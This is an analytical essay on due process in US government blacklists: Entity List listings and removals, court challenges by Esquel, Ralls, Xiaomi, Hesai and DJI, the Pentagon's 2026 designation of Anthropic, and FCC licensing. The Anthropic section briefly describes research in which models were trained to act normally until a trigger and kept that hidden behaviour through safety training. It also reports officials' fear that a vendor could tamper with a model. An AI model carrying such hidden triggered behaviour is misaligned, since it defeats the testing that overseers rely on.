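The published reasons for a listing are usually a sentence or two. In October 2024, BIS added 26 names in *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024). It gave the same reason for seven Pakistani parties, their "contributions to Pakistan's ballistic missile program". One of them, Metal Paint Products, could only guess which sales BIS meant. BIS accused Small Leopard Electronics, a Chinese company, of repeatedly stalling and evading officials during end-use checks, which is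 specific enough to answer. BIS also gave one company's name as Detail Technology (HK) in three places and Detail Technology (YR) in a fourth, an error a company would want to correct before publication.

Exporters now need a licence to supply any of the 26 with anything covered by American export rules, and BIS refuses applications by default. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. BIS also advises American companies to treat any dealing with a listed party as a warning sign, so a listed company can lose business that needs no licence.

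The committee can have BIS send an exporter an is-informed letter about a particular customer instead of adding that customer to the list. The customer may find out only when a supplier stops selling to it.

### Asking to come off

Any listed party can ask the committee to remove or change its entry by writing to the chair in English and giving reasons. The Commerce Department estimates that each request takes about 15 hours of work, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). The chair sends the request to every member department, and they vote within 30 days of receiving it. The rules set no deadline for the chair to send it.

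BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. This wording is better suited to a company that has reformed than to one that did nothing wrong.

Adding a name to the Entity List takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Suppose four departments vote on a harmless company, and each has an independent 80% chance of recognizing that it is harmless. A majority of at least three would vote to remove it 82% of the time, but all four would do so only 41% of the time. Real departments share evidence and talk to each other, so the gap is probably smaller, but the rule still makes a mistaken listing harder to reverse than to make.

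The case for requiring a unanimous vote to remove a company is that nobody can recall goods once they have reached a hostile army, and that the one department with good intelligence shouldn't be outvoted by three without it. If only one department objects, another that favours removal can also take the matter to a higher committee, which doesn't need to be unanimous. The company can't do that itself, so it depends on a department being willing to do it.

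A company that asks to come off the list gets a written answer. Under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which CustomsMobile showed as still in force in August 2026, the letter only has to state the decision and that it is final. Officials don't have to give reasons, and the company can't appeal to the Under Secretary. An American exporter refused a licence for one shipment gets both reasons and a right of appeal. The committee that listed the company is therefore the only body that hears its case, and Congress has exempted these decisions from ordinary court review.

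BIS says the committee also reviews the list every year to see whether the grounds for each listing still apply. Additions outnumbered removals in the notices that announced Sandvine's listing and removal. In February 2024 BIS added two parties and removed one. In October it added 26 and removed two, one of which, Hefei Bitland, came off because it had dissolved, according to BIS's announcement. BIS has to publish a removal because it changes the regulations, but it sends a refusal only to the company that asked. Outsiders can therefore count successful requests but not failed ones.

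### Changji Esquel's lawsuit

Changji Esquel Textile, owned by the family-run Hong Kong shirtmaker Esquel Group, runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. The US government says China imprisons Uyghurs and other minorities in the region and subjects them to forced labour. In July 2020 the committee added the mill and ten other companies to the Entity List. BIS accused the mill of "the practice of forced labor involving members of Muslim minority groups".

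Esquel Group (2021) says it had no warning and received no meaningful response, though it had been sending business documents to the committee since September 2020. It sued on 6 July 2021 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply until the case was decided. The judge set a hearing for 6 August. On 31 July the committee decided to remove the mill, subject to conditions. The timing suggests that the lawsuit prompted the committee to act after ten months, though the vote may have been due anyway.

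Since removal requires unanimity, every department was presumably willing to remove the mill from the list on the right terms. The two sides cancelled the hearing so they could settle those terms. But the government would not give a removal date, according to Esquel Group, and American customs officers were meanwhile detaining shipments from the group's factories outside China. The company went back to court at the end of August.

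In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. et al v. Raimondo et al* (2021), Judge Reggie Walton refused Esquel's request for an injunction. He found nothing in the regulations that required BIS to tell a listed company the facts behind its listing. Even if BIS had to, he could not say that the charge of forced labour gave Esquel too little information. Esquel also complained that officials had ignored its clean audits. Walton said this was an attack on the quality of the decision, which Congress had barred him from reviewing in an export case.

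The company appealed, and three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in July 2022. Katsas (2022) wrote the unanimous opinion in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*. Esquel's main argument was a plausible reading of the statute. Congress told Commerce to keep a list of foreign threats under a policy that mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. The statute mentions human rights only in a different paragraph, so Esquel argued that Commerce couldn't list anyone for abusing them. Katsas answered that Congress had also let Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act and had nowhere forbidden listing companies for human rights abuses.

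To win on ultra vires review, Esquel had to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory prohibition. An ordinary misreading of the law isn't enough. Katsas repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

Katsas's answer on the regulations matters more to other listed companies. Esquel argued that BIS had no "specific and articulable facts" about the mill. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could be ultra vires, and said that in any case this kind of review did not call for judges to "flyspeck" an agency's findings. The standard for listing may well guide the committee, but a company can't get a court to check whether the committee had any facts to support a listing.

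The judges didn't decide Esquel's claim that its due process rights had been breached, because the company didn't rely on that claim when it asked for the injunction. They also didn't decide whether the mill used forced labour. Spencer Nelson of Global Labor Justice, a labour-rights group that supported the government in the case, welcomed the result as a warning to companies that profit from forced labour, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker*. Esquel told Just Style, in *US judge blocks Esquel request to remove Xinjiang unit from Entity List*, that it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, two factories in Mauritius and more than 7,000 jobs worldwide because of the listing.

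If the charge was true, those losses are roughly what the list is meant to cause, although the workers in Mauritius had done nothing wrong. If it was false, the losses came from a mistake that nobody independent ever looked for. Esquel's audits don't settle whether the charge was true, since workers in Xinjiang may be afraid to tell an auditor the truth. But the committee had voted to take the mill off the list on conditions that neither judge described, and a year later it was still listed.

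### Sandvine's reforms

Sandvine, based in Canada, sells deep packet inspection technology, which lets network operators examine internet traffic and block some of it. The committee listed the company in February 2024. According to the Federal Register (2024) notice, the Egyptian government used Sandvine's technology to monitor the web on a mass scale, censor news, and target political actors and human-rights activists.

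Sandvine did not sue. It hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to help it choose reforms and to "advocate before key U.S. government officials" (Paul, Weiss, *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*). BIS announced Sandvine's removal just under eight months after the listing (*Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024). Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. It had also changed its leadership, set up an ethics committee to vet business decisions, and dedicated profits to protecting human rights.

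Matthew Borman, the senior BIS official quoted in the announcement, called the case an example of using the list "to shape corporate behavior". By that measure it succeeded. BIS had named one country in its public reason for the listing, and the company withdrew from 56. A court would probably not have ordered so broad a withdrawal.

When Sandvine came off the list, it had finished leaving only 32 of those countries (57%), so the committee was relying partly on promises. Access Now, a digital-rights group, welcomed the reforms in *Proceed with caution* (2024) but didn't want the case to become a precedent for removing companies too early. The Committee to Protect Journalists signed a letter calling for stronger oversight of the company's new human-rights processes and more transparency about them. BIS said Commerce and the State Department would closely monitor the commitments, but it didn't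 say what would happen if Sandvine broke them.

BIS gave its reasons for removing Sandvine in the press release, but in the legal notice it wrote only that the committee had acted on information received and on its own review. Another listed company could copy Sandvine's reforms, but it couldn't tell which of them had persuaded the committee, or whether leaving twenty countries would have been enough.

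### ZTE's settlement

The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE was by far the guiltiest of the three companies, but it spent the least time under the restrictions. The committee listed it and a subsidiary on 8 March 2016 over a scheme to send controlled American goods to Iran through shell companies. Sixteen days later, after ZTE made "binding commitments" to the government, BIS suspended the restrictions in *Temporary General License* (2016). The licence ran to the end of June, and BIS could renew it if the government decided, "in its sole discretion", that ZTE was cooperating.

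BIS extended the licence four times while ZTE negotiated a settlement. In March 2017 the company agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties, according to Baker McKenzie's *U.S. Government Removes ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun from Entity List* (2017). It pleaded guilty and was to pay nearly $900 million of that, according to Fortune's *U.S. Removes China's ZTE From Trade Blacklist* (2017), and the government suspended further penalties on condition that ZTE kept to the deal. The committee removed both companies from the list on 29 March. They had been on it for 386 days, and the restrictions had applied on 16 of those days.

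The listing worked as a threat. ZTE knew that officials could cut it off from American suppliers by not renewing a licence, and that they would reassess its cooperation at each renewal. The threat probably led to a better settlement than prosecution alone would have. The licences also protected ZTE's American suppliers, who would otherwise have lost a large customer immediately.

But the committee said it removed ZTE because the company had "performed their undertakings to the U.S. Government in a timely manner". The test in the regulations is instead whether the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to recur. The independent monitor and suspended penalties in the settlement gave some assurance on that point, and the committee may have been thinking of them.

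On the same day, the committee listed ZTE's former chief executive, Shi Lirong, and published unusually good reasons. BIS named the internal ZTE report that Shi had signed and said it described a plan to use shell companies to get controlled goods to Iran. Shi could have responded by denying the signature or disputing what the report meant. BIS evidently can publish a specific reason when the evidence allows. By contrast, BIS pointed to classified and law-enforcement information and the company's business secrets for its reasons for removing ZTE.

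### Companies that listed companies own

In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which one or more listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30% of a factory in Vietnam and another owns 25%, the restrictions cover the factory even if the committee has never considered it.

Without the rule that extends listings to subsidiaries, a listed company could buy through one. But the rule means an exporter can no longer rely on the published names and has to work out who owns its customer. BIS doesn't give the subsidiary even the one-sentence reason it usually gives a listed company. The subsidiary can ask the committee to change its owner's entry to exclude it, but that takes the same unanimous vote as removal from the list.

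BIS suspended this change in November 2025, until 9 November 2026. Unless it has extended the suspension, the rule is now back in force.

### What the list does well and badly

Because BIS publishes the names, exporters know whom they can't supply, listed companies know their status, and outsiders can object. Access Now and the Committee to Protect Journalists could criticise Sandvine's removal only because BIS had announced it and described the reforms. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, nobody outside knew enough to make a similar complaint.

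The standard for listing is loose, but BIS asked for public comments on it in 2007 before adopting it the next year. It did the same with the procedure for removal, so companies could learn that the procedure existed without suing or waiting for a leak. Even suspected suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme can read these rules. A community bank left off the trusted-partner list would be better informed if it had similar ones.

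BIS could give more detailed reasons for its listings without harming security. It can't publish evidence that would expose an informant or an intercepted message, but it could often give a date, a shipment or a type of product, as it came close to doing with Shi Lirong. In Esquel's case, it could perhaps have said whether the charge rested on the mill's own hiring or on general reports about textile factories in Xinjiang, since the company would need to answer each in a completely different way.

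The lack of an independent reviewer is harder to defend. A committee drawn from several departments is a better check than one official, because Commerce and Defense may want different things. But its members have usually heard the evidence from each other, and a company that requests removal is asking them to admit they were wrong. Courts can review files of this kind. In August 2026 Judge Wang (2026), of the Court of International Trade, considered a refusal to remove Camel Group from a separate government list for forced labour, based on the agency's own record.

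Removal by bargaining has advantages, since it got guilty pleas from ZTE and a new business model from Sandvine, but it rewards companies that have something to give up. ZTE could plead guilty and pay, and Sandvine could leave Egypt and its neighbours. A company listed by mistake has no misconduct to stop and can offer only documents, which Esquel spent ten months sending. Sandvine and Esquel are not fully comparable, because Sandvine is Canadian and Esquel's mill is in Xinjiang, where officials had much more reason to doubt what a company told them. Still, a procedure meant to correct errors should be easiest for innocent companies, and this one seems to be easier for companies that can change their conduct.

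## Blacklists and secret evidence in court: Ralls, Xiaomi and Anthropic

Esquel lost mainly because Congress had exempted export decisions from ordinary court review. Companies on other government blacklists have done better, even when officials cited national security and kept some evidence secret. Judges rarely tell officials whom to trust, but they have required them to show a company the unclassified part of the case against it and consider its reply before making a final decision. Courts disagree about whether the Pentagon had to do this for Anthropic, which it blacklisted three months before the export order.

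### The wind farms near a Navy range

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy uses for weapons training. After closing the deal, Ralls reported it to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. CFIUS told Ralls to stop building. In September President Barack Obama ordered it to sell the projects within 90 days. He cited "credible evidence" that Ralls might harm national security, but nobody showed the company that evidence.

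Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's judgement in such cases. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided she could still consider whether the procedure was fair. She then dismissed the claim, finding that Ralls had lost no protected interest and had received enough process anyway.

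In July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reversed her ruling. Henderson (2014), in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.*, reasoned that Ralls owned the projects under state law once the deal closed, so it had property to lose. The government argued that a buyer who doesn't seek approval first accepts the risk, but the judges did not agree that Ralls had given up its rights that way.

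The judges then applied the *Mathews* balancing test. Ralls had met CFIUS officials and given them a presentation, but it had to guess what worried them. According to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, the court required the government to give Ralls notice, the unclassified information behind the decision, and a chance to rebut it. Wakeman (2014) noted in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* that no federal court had previously considered due process in CFIUS cases.

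Ralls won little else. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, pointed out that the government typically used to share nothing about its grounds and still doesn't have to share classified material. The court didn't consider whether the wind farms were dangerous. After the government handed over the unclassified evidence, the two sides settled in late 2015. Ralls agreed to sell the projects, and CFIUS raised no objection to its other American wind farms.

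The ruling may also protect fewer companies than it seems to. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) notes that most buyers notify CFIUS before closing, when their property rights are still contingent. These buyers may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than those that notify CFIUS after closing.

### Where the rule came from

The judges in *Ralls* drew on an earlier case about an Iranian opposition group. In 1999 the State Department decided that the National Council of Resistance of Iran was another name for the People's Mojahedin Organization, which it had designated as a terrorist organisation. A designation freezes a group's money in American banks, keeps its foreign members out of the country, and makes it a crime to give the group material support. The Council had no warning of the decision. It could challenge it in court afterwards, but officials could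 show the judges classified material that the Council never saw.

In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit found that the Council could rely on the Constitution because it had a presence in the United States, including an office in Washington. The Secretary of State had followed the statute but still violated the Fifth Amendment. Before designating a group, she had to tell it what she was considering, disclose the unclassified evidence, and let it respond at least in writing. She could skip the advance notice only by showing that it would harm security or foreign policy, for example by prompting the group to empty its bank accounts.

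The judges left the designation in force while officials reconsidered it. In 2010 the same court ruled for the People's Mojahedin on similar grounds. Midpage's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* lists both decisions among the authorities behind *Ralls*. The State Department removed the groups from its list in 2012, eleven years after the first ruling. A party that wins under this rule gets a better-informed decision, but the outcome may be the same.

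### Xiaomi and Luokung

In June 2020 the Pentagon published its first list of "Communist Chinese military companies", more than 20 years after Congress asked for one. President Trump then barred Americans from investing in the listed companies. In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, the Pentagon added the smartphone maker Xiaomi to the list.

Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge could check whether the Pentagon had substantial evidence. That standard is low, since officials need only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept their conclusion. The Pentagon relied on Xiaomi's investments in 5G networks and AI, which have military uses, and on a state award its founder, Lei Jun, had received as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

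Judge Rudolph Contreras found the Pentagon's evidence weak, because many consumer-electronics companies invest in 5G and AI, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004. He also doubted that the matter was urgent, since the Pentagon had not used the list for two decades. In March he blocked the listing, and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop it. That month he also blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, because the Pentagon had interpreted "affiliated with" the Chinese military too loosely.

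Xiaomi got off the Pentagon's list in about four months without promising reforms, as Sandvine did, or pleading guilty, as ZTE did. The Pentagon had to show its evidence to a judge, and the evidence was weak. Commerce's evidence against Esquel may have been much stronger or much weaker, but no judge could review it.

### Hesai and DJI

In 2021 Congress replaced the old list with a broader one, under section 1260H of that year's defence act. The new list covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the army. The Pentagon can't buy from listed companies.

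The Pentagon added Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, to its list in 2024, and Hesai sued. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that government lawyers had concluded they could not win. The Pentagon took Hesai off the list that October and then relisted it on a fuller record. The prospect of court review thus led the Pentagon to strengthen its case before any judge had ruled.

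In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld Hesai's new listing. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that part of the evidence was an article suggesting a link between Hesai and China Electronics Technology Group, which supplies the Chinese military. The Pentagon added the article to the record three weeks after Hesai had asked for judgment, blaming an "administrative error", and Friedman accepted the late addition.

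He also ruled against the drone maker DJI that September. He rejected some of the Pentagon's grounds but accepted that DJI received Chinese state assistance and that armies used its drones. The law firm White & Case took the ruling as a warning that companies need the right facts and early preparation to overcome judges' deference to officials on national security.

In August 2026 the appeals court reopened both cases. DJI lost on three of its four arguments, including due process (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). It won on the fourth because the judges found that Friedman had "erred by relying only on the unclassified record" about DJI's contribution to the defence industry (Chu, 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing*, citing Reuters). The opinion found "no publicly stated rationale" on that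 point, according to *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026). Friedman now has to examine the classified evidence, and DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

Hesai won on due process four days later, in a unanimous opinion by Garcia (2026). Its claim depended on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which an official insult can deprive someone of a protected liberty only if it is combined with the loss of a legal right. Hesai's stigma was the label "Chinese military company", and its loss was eligibility for some government contracts and financing. The court concluded that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, disclosed the unclassified evidence and considered its reply before deciding.

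The Pentagon argued that the mistake was harmless because Hesai would have ended up on the list anyway. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026), the judges wouldn't assume that a reply couldn't have made a difference, because Hesai never had a chance to give one. That is sensible, as the late article shows, because a company can't explain a supposed business link that officials add to the file after it sues. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon redid the procedure, as it had done with the Iranian groups.

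It is not clear why DJI's due process claim failed when Hesai's succeeded. DJI had petitioned the Pentagon before suing, which may have given it more opportunity to be heard.

Courts can block a listing even when the government has compiled a fuller record. On 7 August, in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company, until its case was over. He compared the label to a scarlet letter. Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that he found all three of the Pentagon's grounds factually deficient.

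### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but not those two. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

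On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

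The formal paperwork followed. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each relying on a different statute:

- 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them.
- 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 law on procurement security, covers manipulation by "any person". Officials must normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond before excluding it, but they can act first if the need is urgent.

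Anthropic had to challenge the two letters in different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other letter, along with the posts by Trump and Hegseth, in a trial court in California.

Anthropic had three days' notice of a threat but no notice of the evidence. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the determination under the 2018 law on 19 March, fifteen days after the letter and ten days after it sued. Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but the Pentagon upheld its own decision in June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

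### The government's case

The Pentagon started from a principle most people would accept, that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, applied it to Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that a company that insists on limits stricter than the law might enforce them itself, by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour during an operation. He added that because AI models are hard to inspect, the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that a hostile party controlled.

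Michael also cited Anthropic's behaviour. He said the company had asked for an approval role in operations, and later explained that its leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael accused the company of going to the press during negotiations.

The Pentagon's lawyers later argued that even signing the clause would not have removed the risk, because Anthropic could quietly build its moral judgements into a future model. They also argued that officials would have made the same assessment if the company had refused in private. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a think tank that supports the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) wrote that Anthropic was free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a vendor that reserves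 control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether a critical system will work.

The argument about future models is the best of these, and the Pentagon could have strengthened it with Anthropic's own research. In 2024, the company's researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Testing before deployment is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds. But this is true of every developer's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

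### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin, who had blocked the government's measures since March, ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the main concern in the memo was mistaken. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government didn't dispute this. Anthropic could readily have corrected the error if it had seen the memo, but it saw the Pentagon's reasoning only after suing.

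Lin relied on the line of cases from the Iranian groups through *Ralls* to *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. She reasoned that the Pentagon owed Anthropic a warning and a chance to respond because the designation stigmatized the company and took away its right to compete for government work. Officials had shown no urgency, and they had no secrets to protect because they had filed the entire administrative record on the public docket.

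She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written that the company's "hostile manner through the press" raised its risk level, yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to security, and officials had since discussed working with it on Mythos. The statute concerned adversaries who sabotage systems and didn't authorise a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the ultra vires claim against Trump's order and left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

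The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

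On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the *Esquel* opinion, concluded that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work they considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Karen Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented.

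The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon had to show only that Anthropic might interfere, not that it was an enemy. Lin was mostly answering the false claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. Katsas was describing a fear about how the company might design Claude, which is harder to disprove.

But that fear is also less urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, while the 2018 law normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond. It is hard to see what it would have lost by showing Anthropic the memo and waiting a month. A temporary freeze would have stopped contractors from building Claude into new systems, if the government considered that the urgent step.

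On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and complained that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the wider ban, on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business, is not in force.

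### The No Fly List

Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents who could not board flights brought a similar complaint in *Latif v. Holder*. They had used the official complaints procedure, but the government did not confirm or deny that they were on the No Fly List. In 2014 Judge Anna Brown ruled in Oregon that this violated due process, and ordered officials to create a procedure in which people on the list could learn their status and the reasons for it, and submit evidence in response.

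Officials rewrote the procedure so that an American who can't board a flight can ask whether they are on the list, receive an unclassified summary of the reasons where security allows, and reply before the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes a final decision. The government told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs that they were not on the list. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the new procedure for the remaining plaintiffs, although officials still withheld some of the reasons.

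For years the government argued that telling people their status would help terrorists. It now tells them, and the list still exists. This shows that officials can run a security list while telling people whether they are on it. It doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless, because an agency is unlikely to publicise a suspect who benefited from it.

### Handling evidence that officials can't disclose

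Officials can often write an unclassified summary that leaves out their sources. Suppose an intercepted call suggests that a contractor at a bank is passing files to a foreign company. Officials could tell the bank that one of its outside administrators may be sharing data with a competitor abroad, and ask for its access logs. The bank could then investigate without learning about the call. But the officials who made the decision also write the summary, and they can make it too vague to answer.

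Another method is to let a lawyer with a security clearance read the file for the company. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the Treasury should have pursued either a summary or a cleared lawyer before relying on classified evidence against a charity. The charity still lost because the judges thought neither would have changed the result.

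Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in some security cases. They generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent. An advocate who reads that the client met an agent in Vienna can't ask whether the client was in Vienna. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people facing control orders, which restricted where they could live and whom they could meet, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

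Clearances can also be slow. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its top-secret facility clearance. A list that officials revise at every model launch would need a pool of lawyers who already had clearances.

Judges can also read the classified file in private, as Friedman must now do for DJI. The company loses nothing by this, and officials have a reason to gather real evidence before they act. But the judge hears only one side. A judge who read Michael's memo without hearing from Anthropic would have seen a senior official's plausible warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, and might have had no reason to doubt it. Anthropic's engineers could read the memo and answer it, which is how Lin learned that the warning was wrong.

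## How the United States has handed out radio and television licences

Unlike Ralls, Xiaomi and Anthropic, most applicants for a radio or television licence have not had to fight an accusation. They were competing for a frequency that the government could give to only one of them. Since 1927 the United States has chosen between such applicants by hearing, lottery and auction.

In the early 1920s the Commerce Department gave a radio licence to anyone who asked and set only the frequency, location and hours. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the department had no power to set even those, and stations broadcast over each other until Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office. That Act, and the 1934 Act that created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), required licences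 to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but Congress didn't define the phrase.

In *FCC Licensing*, Blake (1994), a communications lawyer for 30 years, describes the FCC's work in three steps. The FCC sets aside some frequencies for a use such as television, assigns channels to cities (deciding, for example, whether Channel 9 goes to Baltimore, Washington or Richmond), and then picks the company that will run each station. Engineers can largely settle the first two steps, but the third caused most of the trouble.

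### Hearing rivals together

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company asked the FCC for permission to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, at 1230 kilohertz. In May Ashbacker Radio asked to move its station in Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause "intolerable interference" to each other. In June it approved Fetzer's application without a hearing and set Ashbacker's for a hearing on the same day.

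By law the FCC could grant a licence without a hearing but couldn't refuse one without offering the applicant a hearing. When Fetzer and Ashbacker applied for the same frequency, the FCC approved Fetzer's application and set Ashbacker's for a hearing. The FCC argued that it hadn't refused Ashbacker, because the hearing was still to come. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), in an opinion by Justice William Douglas. Ashbacker would have to show why the FCC should take the frequency away from Fetzer, which was much harder than showing that it deserved a vacant one. When two genuine applicants want the same frequency, the FCC must therefore hear both before it approves either.

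Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, thought Congress had left such matters to the agency. He assumed that officials had carefully compared the two applications before granting one. They may have, but the FCC had made no such finding for Ashbacker to dispute. It also had not found that Grand Rapids needed a station too urgently to wait, which might have justified the grant.

Ashbacker's right to a hearing came entirely from the statute. The Court noted that a broadcaster gets no property right in its frequency, and Douglas declined to say whether hearings were wise policy. An organisation that wants early access to a frontier model has no similar statute to rely on.

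### Miami's Channel 10

Television made licences much more valuable. The D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1958) concerned six companies that had competed for one channel. The FCC had compared them on about 13 factors, including their owners' civic activities and their studio plans. With that many factors and no fixed weights, the commissioners could justify choosing almost any applicant.

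Four companies applied for Channel 10 in Miami. The FCC's hearing examiner recommended a local radio company, but in 1957 the commissioners chose a subsidiary of National Airlines. The next year a House subcommittee heard that a Miami lawyer, Thurman Whiteside, had lobbied Commissioner Richard Mack for the airline. Mack, an old friend of Whiteside, had accepted loans from him and a share in an insurance business. Mack resigned in March 1958. Prosecutors charged both men, but the first jury couldn't agree, and a later one acquitted Whiteside.

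Like the airline, other applicants had got friends and politicians to approach commissioners in private. In 1960 the FCC cancelled the award, disqualified three of the four companies and gave the channel to the fourth, L.B. Wilson.

The applicants in Miami had notice, a long public hearing, a written decision with reasons, and a court to appeal to. None of this exposed the lobbying, because the conversations never went into the file, and it took a congressional investigation to uncover them. Notice, reasons and appeal work only if the official who signs the decision bases it on the evidence in the record, so they need a rule against private lobbying. In 1976 Congress added one to the Administrative Procedure Act. Interested outsiders may not privately discuss the merits of a case with the officials who will decide it, and if they do, the agency must put the conversation on the public record.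 The ban covers only formal proceedings, such as the hearings the FCC held, so it does not apply to most government decisions.

### The 1965 criteria

In 1965 the FCC published a policy statement on how it compared applicants for broadcast licences. The statement, reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting*, named two aims: the best practicable service, and spreading control of the media among many owners. The FCC was more open about its standards than New York's housing authority, which in the *Holmes* case allegedly had none that applicants could discover.

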